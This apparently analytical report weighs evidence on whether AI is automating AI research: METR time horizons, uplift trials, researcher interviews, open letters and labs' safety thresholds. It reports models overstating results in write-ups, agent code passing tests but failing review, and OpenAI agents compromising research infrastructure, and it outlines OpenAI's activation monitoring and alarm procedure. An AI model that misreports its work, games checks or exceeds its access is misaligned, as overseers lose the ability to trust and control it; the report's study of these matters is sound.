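METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, timed on human experts, at which it would expect a model to succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, the organisation pays professionals to complete over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

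chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon and a *b* of 1 would have an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything an employee does in two hours, because METR times people who are new to the project and gives them clear instructions. Results also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at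 another third and had mixed results on the rest.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. At the more recent pace of every four months, they grow eightfold a year. METR found at the outset that a hyperbolic curve, the shape a runaway feedback loop would produce, fitted the data much worse than an exponential. A feedback loop could have shortened the doubling time since then, but so could a one-off improvement in training methods.

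The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would multiply every horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could distort the doubling time too.

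### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it had too few of these for strong models. If horizons double every four months, they will grow from 16 hours to 128 hours in a year, which is more than three working weeks. Timing several skilled people on each task of that length would be slow and expensive.

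METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks, for which METR relies on estimates of how long people would take, and that some abilities continued to improve exponentially.

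The update also includes more open-ended work, at which the models did worse. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test-design result matters for self-improvement because Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation one of the most plausible barriers to it.

Open-ended work is harder to measure because a program can't grade it. METR had to ask its own researchers whether a proposed test was good, which takes expert time and leaves room for disagreement. The same problem makes research taste hard to train, so models are likely to be weakest at some of the abilities that are hardest to test.

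### METR's trials with developers

Benchmarks measure what a model can do alone, so METR has tried to measure how much AI helps people. In the first half of 2025, it ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, who could use AI on some tasks but not on others. The developers thought AI had made them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (METR, 2025). METR also gave some of the trial's tasks to an AI agent working alone. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review.

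The trial is good evidence about early-2025 tools used by people who knew their projects well, but it provides little evidence about the tools of late 2026. Its more lasting lesson is that developers can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain why in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Many more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who refuse are the people AI helps most, the trial will underestimate AI's effect. For example, if AI doubled the speed of five developers and did nothing for another five, the average speedup would be 1.5 times. If three of the first five stayed away, the average among the remaining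 developers would be only about 1.3 times.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who was willing to join. Some developers now ran several agents at once and switched between them, so METR could no longer reliably measure how long each task took.

The refusals suggest that many developers value AI highly, but they don't show that it makes developers much faster, since those in the first trial were wrong about its effect on their speed. As AI improves, it will be harder to find people willing to work without it, so controlled measurements of researcher uplift may become rarer as they become more important.

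### Tests of open-ended research

Two experiments have looked more directly at whether AI could do research by itself. In one, described in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose it because the models had never seen the paper describing it. The models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and Epoch AI compared the improvement from their best method with that from the human one.

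GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which would be a serious fault in an automated researcher that nobody was checking. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

The comparison was demanding because Epoch AI picked a method that had succeeded, and most research ideas fail. An ordinary researcher given the same budget might not have matched it either. The test therefore shows that these models could not reproduce a good human result on demand, but it does not show that they were worse than a typical researcher.

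In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to work on each question, and the paper's human authors then graded the result. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation". It avoids ordinary peer review, which they consider overstretched and partly a matter of luck, and the agents could not have found the answers online.

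The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the researchers who wrote the two papers clearly rejected the results. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same failures when they repeated the test with a different model and different supporting tools. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who already have an answer may grade a different approach harshly. But that bias would most likely lead them to dispute a different answer, and the agents' main problem was that they barely had one to dispute.

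Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work outside machine learning, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch AI similarly concluded that the models could not yet automate its jobs.

### How progress can double while agents fail at research

The experiments tested whether agents could finish research by themselves, while METR's assessment concerned a company in which people and AI work together. Suppose a researcher at such a company spends one day of a five-day week choosing experiments and interpreting results, and four days on engineering. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, the week's work takes 1.4 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Under Cotra's square-root rule, algorithms would then improve about 1.9 times as fast. Overall progress would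 be 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, depending on whether algorithms previously accounted for half or two-thirds of it.

An agent that was useless at choosing experiments could therefore speed up AI progress considerably. But even if AI did the engineering instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the gain:

| Share of research time spent on judgement | Highest possible researcher uplift | Highest possible pace of AI progress |
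|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5× | 1.6–1.8× |
| 10% | 10× | 2.1–2.4× |
| 5% | 20× | 2.7–3.3× |

If METR's central estimates are right, AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. By this rough calculation, AI could do this without any research taste, but the speedup would be close to the limit if judgement takes a fifth of researchers' time. Accounting for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which the table ignores, would lower the limits. For progress to become ten times as fast on the same supply of chips, AI would almost certainly have to take over much of the judgement as well.

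METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which make up most benchmarks, and this also helps explain the difference. Anthropic's models could have started improving twice as fast at these tasks without getting better any faster at choosing research questions. Such progress still contributes to the feedback loop, because better engineering helps build the next model, but it doesn't show that full recursive self-improvement is getting closer at the same rate.

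The outside experiments may also understate what AI companies can do, because the companies have better models than they release and far more compute to run them. But the UK government's AI Security Institute described much the same division of labour in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026. AI agents write code, fix research infrastructure, run experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

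## Interviews, surveys and signed statements

Researchers at AI companies mostly share their employers' expectation that AI will automate AI research, but they disagree about how fast progress would then be. Academic researchers are more sceptical of an explosion. More than a thousand company employees have asked for tools to slow automated AI development if necessary, and 22 experts, including OpenAI's chief scientist, have warned governments about an intelligence explosion. The signatures are good evidence of concern inside the companies, but they don't commit any employer to slowing down.

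### Twenty-five interviews

The most detailed interviews are in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The interviewers invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to an interview in August or September 2025. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through conference workshops on related topics. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom the interviewers asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier AI company, four had left one, and nine were academics. The rest worked at other technology companies or nonprofits.

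Seventeen participants described much the same path to automation, in which AI first makes researchers faster, then handles parts of projects under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. They differed on what would happen after that. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. One researcher at a frontier company expected gradual change and rejected the idea that "one day somebody will try it and get it working".

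Twenty participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would amplify the other risks. They may not all have thought an intelligence explosion likely. The interviewers defined it as a process that eventually needs no human intervention, so someone who expected progress to become ten times faster under human direction could still have doubted that an explosion would happen.

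Participants most often named coding ability as a sign that rapid acceleration was coming. One professor would look for a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. Others would look for AI that could train a small model almost unaided, or make researchers ten times as productive. A PhD student would be impressed by a new training method that AI had proposed and shown to work on a large model.

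One company researcher planned around METR's time horizons and thought a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away. At four months per doubling, AI would reach that horizon in spring 2027. METR has since found long horizons hard to measure, so it may be unclear when AI passes that point.

Progress in coding alone would not convince many of the doubters. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell which were good. In the experiments of 2026, agents completed the engineering but made little progress on the research questions, which supports this distinction.

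Participants raised compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some thought developers could overcome a compute shortage through engineering, while others thought physical limits might prevent an explosion. The results of the formal models also depend heavily on whether such a shortage can be overcome. However, the number of people who mention a limit is weak evidence of how much it would constrain progress.

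### Companies and universities

Most of the current company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. There were exceptions, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

Company participants said that they regularly discussed self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in universities risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher attributed insiders' confidence to having watched models overcome one supposed limit after another. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

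Twenty participants had a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Half expected companies to keep the models internal, and four expected a public release. If the first group is right, outsiders might not notice a takeoff until it was well under way. The abstract gives a different figure, with 17 of 25 participants expecting companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. One author categorised the themes alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts, so the counts are best treated as approximate.

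The interviews also took place just before the period in which METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. Some participants may have changed their minds since.

### Why new evidence may not settle the argument

CSET held a closed workshop in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and published its findings in January 2026. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for immediately, but disagreed about how likely it was. Those with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

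The workshop report describes four ways automation could proceed:

- **Explosion:** AI makes research 20% more productive at first, then 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times, and quickly overcomes each bottleneck.
- **Fizzle:** AI automates more and more of the research, but each improvement contributes too little to the next, so abilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI never learns to do some of the necessary work, and that work limits the overall pace.
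- **Expanding pie:** People keep finding new kinds of useful work that AI can't yet do, so progress may be very fast while they remain essential.

Someone who expects an expanding pie could predict both a fast takeoff and a lasting role for human researchers.

CSET warns that both sides can explain away evidence against their views. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one side can see a basic weakness, while the other sees poor software that developers will soon fix. Each side could also interpret METR's later finding of a twofold speedup at Anthropic to fit its own view.

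CSET suggests watching how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and setting strategy. But evidence about AI's ability to propose ideas and set strategy may appear only shortly before full automation. Participants disagreed about whether AI that excelled at AI research would be good at much else. If such AI needed a lot of new data or slow trial and error in each field, society would have more time to respond.

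### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

Few surveys have directly covered takeoff speed. One that did is a small pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. That would be a threefold acceleration. If effective compute normally grew tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in those two years.

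| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concludes that seeing AI succeed at such projects would resolve most of the disagreement, almost entirely by changing the superforecasters' minds. Even then, both groups would think a threefold acceleration unlikely, perhaps partly because it would have to happen before 2029. The experts thought such an acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

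The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the effects on society. The survey covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration.

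These figures are only suggestive. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and the participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. The forecast is still open, because the last two-year period that could count runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about two-thirds of the required speed, but it uses a different measure and covers only one company.

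The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public. It designed a survey in late 2025 to study how AI research might lead to an intelligence explosion. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* highlights indirect signs, such as coding scores, hiring and data centres, rather than takeoff speed. The median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, on a set of 15 problems.

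The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a June 2026 survey on when AGI would arrive, how METR's time horizons would grow and how AI would affect society by 2040. Answers to these questions would not show whether the panel expected a fast takeoff.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The tools would make it possible to slow down later, and the statement does not ask for a slowdown now. It warns that AI's abilities might outrun people's capacity to understand or control them, but says the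 size of the acceleration is hard to predict.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 signatories by 2 August.

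The signatories included Amodei and Clark of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, Sekhon of Google DeepMind and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. Zhao wrote that frontier companies were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Zhao's expectation is more definite than the one Google DeepMind researchers expressed in *From AGI to ASI*, but it is a personal view and doesn't cover how fast AI would improve afterwards.

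thezvi infers from the letter that many employees expect a rapid acceleration and are terrified of it. Some of the 70 public comments support this. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that AI had already "significantly increased our rate of progress", and that he didn't know whether the trend would level off. An anonymous colleague described an internal debate over whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four".

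Others signed for more cautious reasons. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI could do more harm than good, but wanted any attempt to be well planned. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wasn't sure that automated AI research was the right thing to pace. We therefore can't infer from the number of signatures how many employees expect an explosion.

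The letter is a request to a government and doesn't commit any company to slowing down, even one whose chief executive signed it. Some signatories said they were speaking only for themselves. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This suggests the request had some support from the company as well as its staff. But the signatories also say that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone, so a company could support the letter and keep going at full speed until others agreed to stop.

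### The September warning

The second statement is a research paper with a list of policy proposals, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Chan, Winter and colleagues write that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They think this could compress years of progress into months or less.

The 22 authors include Pachocki, Clark, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Most of the others work at universities or policy organisations. Dawn Song is listed under the University of California, Berkeley, but is also a vice president at Meta. According to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so their employers have not adopted the paper's forecasts or proposals.

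Pachocki's name on the paper is still informative because the paper makes a stronger claim than OpenAI's June statement. OpenAI said only that AI "may" do "a significant fraction" of the company's research by March 2028. The paper uses the word "most", although its timeframe of "a few years" allows more time.

Chan and colleagues also illustrate how fast progress could become if AI fully automated AI research. They use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, all above 1. If *r* stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

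This is a conditional calculation, not a forecast. The paper calls the evidence on compute mixed and finds no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop. It also says that AI's help with research has not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that self-improving AI "will create" an explosion, but later notes that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

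The calculation uses published estimates of *r*, so it does not independently confirm them. The paper is useful mainly as evidence that senior people at competing companies consider the reasoning serious enough to bring to governments.

Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to do three things:

1. Find out how far companies have automated AI research, by considering mandatory reports and independent checks.
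2. Develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion.
3. Prepare society for its effects.

The proposed reports would cover how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving, how companies supervise their internal systems and what has gone wrong. Companies would also disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Whitfill and Wu had to guess part of this split when they estimated whether researchers could replace experiments, so disclosure could narrow one of the largest uncertainties about takeoff.

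According to 정 (2026), in the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, the paper also proposes stationing supervisors inside companies and creating ways to reduce or pause AI development that fails safety standards. Field and colleagues' interviewees were divided over fixed "red lines" for self-improvement, but almost all favoured more transparency. More researchers therefore probably support the request for reporting than the power to pause development.

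### Who answers, who signs and who works at a lab

Only 14% of the researchers Field and colleagues invited took part. People who find an intelligence explosion interesting or worrying are probably more willing to discuss it for an hour. The researchers were also found by searching for papers on self-improvement, which favours people who take the subject seriously enough to write about it, including some critics. The study is therefore better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how common each view is.

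A different problem with the letter is that nobody knows what the people who didn't sign it think. They may disagree, distrust government, fear for their careers or not have seen it. On the first day, 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that at least some were wary of being identified. Anthropic employees supplied nearly half the signatures, though the company is far smaller than Google. Its founders' long-standing concern with safety attracts staff who share it, so the difference can't be taken as a measure of what each company's models can do.

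Pachocki, Clark and Song put their names to both statements, so the September paper does not show an entirely separate group of experts reaching the same conclusion.

People's expectations about AI affect where they work, so company and academic respondents are already selected groups. Interview participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier companies. Someone who thinks AI will soon level off has less reason to join one or to accept pay that depends on its future value. Academia has a selection effect too, since a culture that rewards criticism may discourage people from defending dramatic forecasts, so academic doubt is not a neutral standard for judging company confidence.

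Company researchers see unreleased models and internal results, so some of their confidence may be justified. Former employees could help separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of working for the company. The four in the interview study had mixed views, but that is too few people to support a conclusion, and they may also have left because of what they believed. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. If the most alarmed employees leave and the most sceptical researchers never join, a survey of current staff will miss both groups.

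## Safety thresholds, company filings and promises to slow down

In November 2026 Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its own safety threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. Such a forecast is more informative than a signature on an open letter, because the company's policy attaches consequences to it. But the policy calls for slowing down only if Anthropic is well ahead of its competitors or all of them are careful. OpenAI's policy requires a halt, though at a much higher threshold. When OpenAI restricted some of its training that summer, it used most of the freed computing power for other work.

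### What the policies count as automated research

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives two ways for the company to reach the threshold. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" AI to improve at twice the normal rate, that automation plausibly account for much of the change, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

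Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the rate, it would grow 81-fold. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement:

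| Threshold | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Models could replace all research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports |
| OpenAI: High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tighter security |
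| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires much faster progress than Anthropic's. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, progress at five times the normal rate would multiply it by about 59,000 in a year. By Redwood Research's formula, AI would have to make researchers about 34 times as productive to reach that rate with the same compute, compared with 5.3 times to double the normal rate. The acceleration must also last several months. Three months at that speed would give OpenAI 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate.

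OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator. The "superhuman research scientist" criterion is meant to give earlier warning, but the framework doesn't define the term. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, notes that models are already superhuman in some narrow ways and asks what more would count. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has reached the threshold. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside group had evaluated.

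OpenAI's threshold is therefore harder to reach but triggers a stronger response. Anthropic's gives earlier warning but leads mainly to security and monitoring work. A late threshold with a firm halt might still work if progress accelerates gradually, but in an intelligence explosion several months could be most of the time available.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set two similar thresholds. One was AI progress at roughly twice the 2020 to 2024 rate, and the other was a system that could do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, for about the same cost. The main response was better protection against theft of the model. The first version, from May 2024, instead gave algorithmic progress three times as fast as an example. The threshold may have barely changed, since by Cotra's reasoning tripling the speed of algorithmic progress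 could double the speed of overall progress.

### How the thresholds changed

The first policies focused less on AI that could speed up AI development than on AI that could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated this ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made it a checkpoint for further testing instead, and added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. OpenAI's 2023 framework covered both abilities under "model autonomy". In 2025 OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category because it considered a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" in AI's abilities a distinct danger.

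In March 2025 Anthropic divided its threshold into two levels: full automation of entry-level AI research, and dramatic acceleration. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. But Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds. A sceptic could suspect the company of dropping a test that its next model might have met. Anthropic also dropped a more important promise, to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new policy separates the company's plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic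 "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace.

In July Anthropic ruled out another way of meeting the threshold. If AI's help only kept progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, Anthropic wouldn't count this as dramatic acceleration, even though researchers might be far more productive. So if Ramez Naam is right that better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing, Anthropic could automate a great deal of research without meeting the acceleration test.

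### The February and August risk reports

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. In its February report, it argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

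The report cited a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which the doubling test is meant to detect.

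METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other later evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covered the company's models as of 15 July, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speedup in 2025, but believed its models had since been a "key factor" in sustaining it.

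METR also saw the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report and thought the public version understated how much progress had sped up.

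Readers of the public report couldn't tell whether "less than a factor of 2" meant something closer to 1.97 or to 1.2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, since METR's later estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration had a margin of error many times larger. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic were inclined to think that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July. Neither organisation's numbers were conclusive, and the policy's questions about cause and future acceleration require judgement anyway.

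The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, can demand an outside review of any risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not demanded one for the August report.

### Three versions of a securities filing

Anthropic's account of the threshold changed quickly once it had to describe its risks to investors. In its filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and by then it also thought it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

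The day before, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. The company did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and the model seemed far from able to replace the research staff. The two documents are compatible because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

It makes sense to act on expectations, because a company that waited for benchmark scores to show faster progress would act too late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't describe because of Anthropic's redactions.

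The declaration still indicates how fast Anthropic expects AI to improve, because of how the policy defines the threshold. The company hasn't said that its models will soon be able to replace its researchers, so it appears to be relying on the acceleration test. If so, it officially expects AI to improve at least twice as fast as normal, largely because of automation, and thinks further acceleration is likely. This is more definite than the June essay, which gave no figure, but far short of forecasting a tenfold acceleration.

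Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk in a securities filing, so its lawyers have reason to warn too much rather than too little. The commercial incentive for hype, which some observers suspected was behind the June essay, also encourages excessive warnings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The November amendment disclosed $895.4 billion of compute commitments, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company with such commitments would find a long pause very expensive.

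It is unclear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. Some of the policy's strictest rules apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. These rules require an outside review if Anthropic heavily redacts its report on such a model, and they include the company's conditional promises to delay. If the threshold has been met only on the basis of an expectation, and no particular model has crossed it, Anthropic could argue that some of these rules don't yet apply. In the filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

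### When Anthropic would stop

In its June essay, Anthropic described what a joint pause would require. Several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Verification is the hardest part. Anthropic says a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many other uses, and whoever cheated could take the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union verified limits on nuclear missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but Anthropic notes that such verification systems took decades to build. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would accomplish much less, because it would change who was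 in front without creating the wider deliberation Anthropic wants.

ControlAI called the essay's language deliberately vague and stressed that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had committed to a pause. It quoted Clark's remark to CNN that "We're going to keep building it." ControlAI was right about the essay, but Anthropic's safety policy does contain promises to delay development and deployment, in two situations:

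- **Anthropic is well ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

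If Anthropic and two competitors were about equally advanced and one competitor was careless, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic wouldn't be well ahead and not every competitor would be careful. Anthropic cites this kind of race as its reason for not making unconditional promises. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but outsiders can't hold it to that in the same way.

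### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best test so far of how a company behaves when its safeguards fail. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used in training. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

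During the pause, OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't need to slow its own work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Amodei called for an industry slowdown the following month.

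OpenAI imposed further restrictions on 7 August for a separate reason. It could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Its framework requires a halt for a Critical model until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research environments. Many of the model's workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard, while others continued.

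This doesn't clearly break the framework, because the evidence about Astra was preliminary and OpenAI was already defining stronger safeguards. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are good enough, and therefore how long a halt lasts. The framework has the same rule for Critical self-improvement, where it might produce a few weeks of partial restrictions rather than a long stop.

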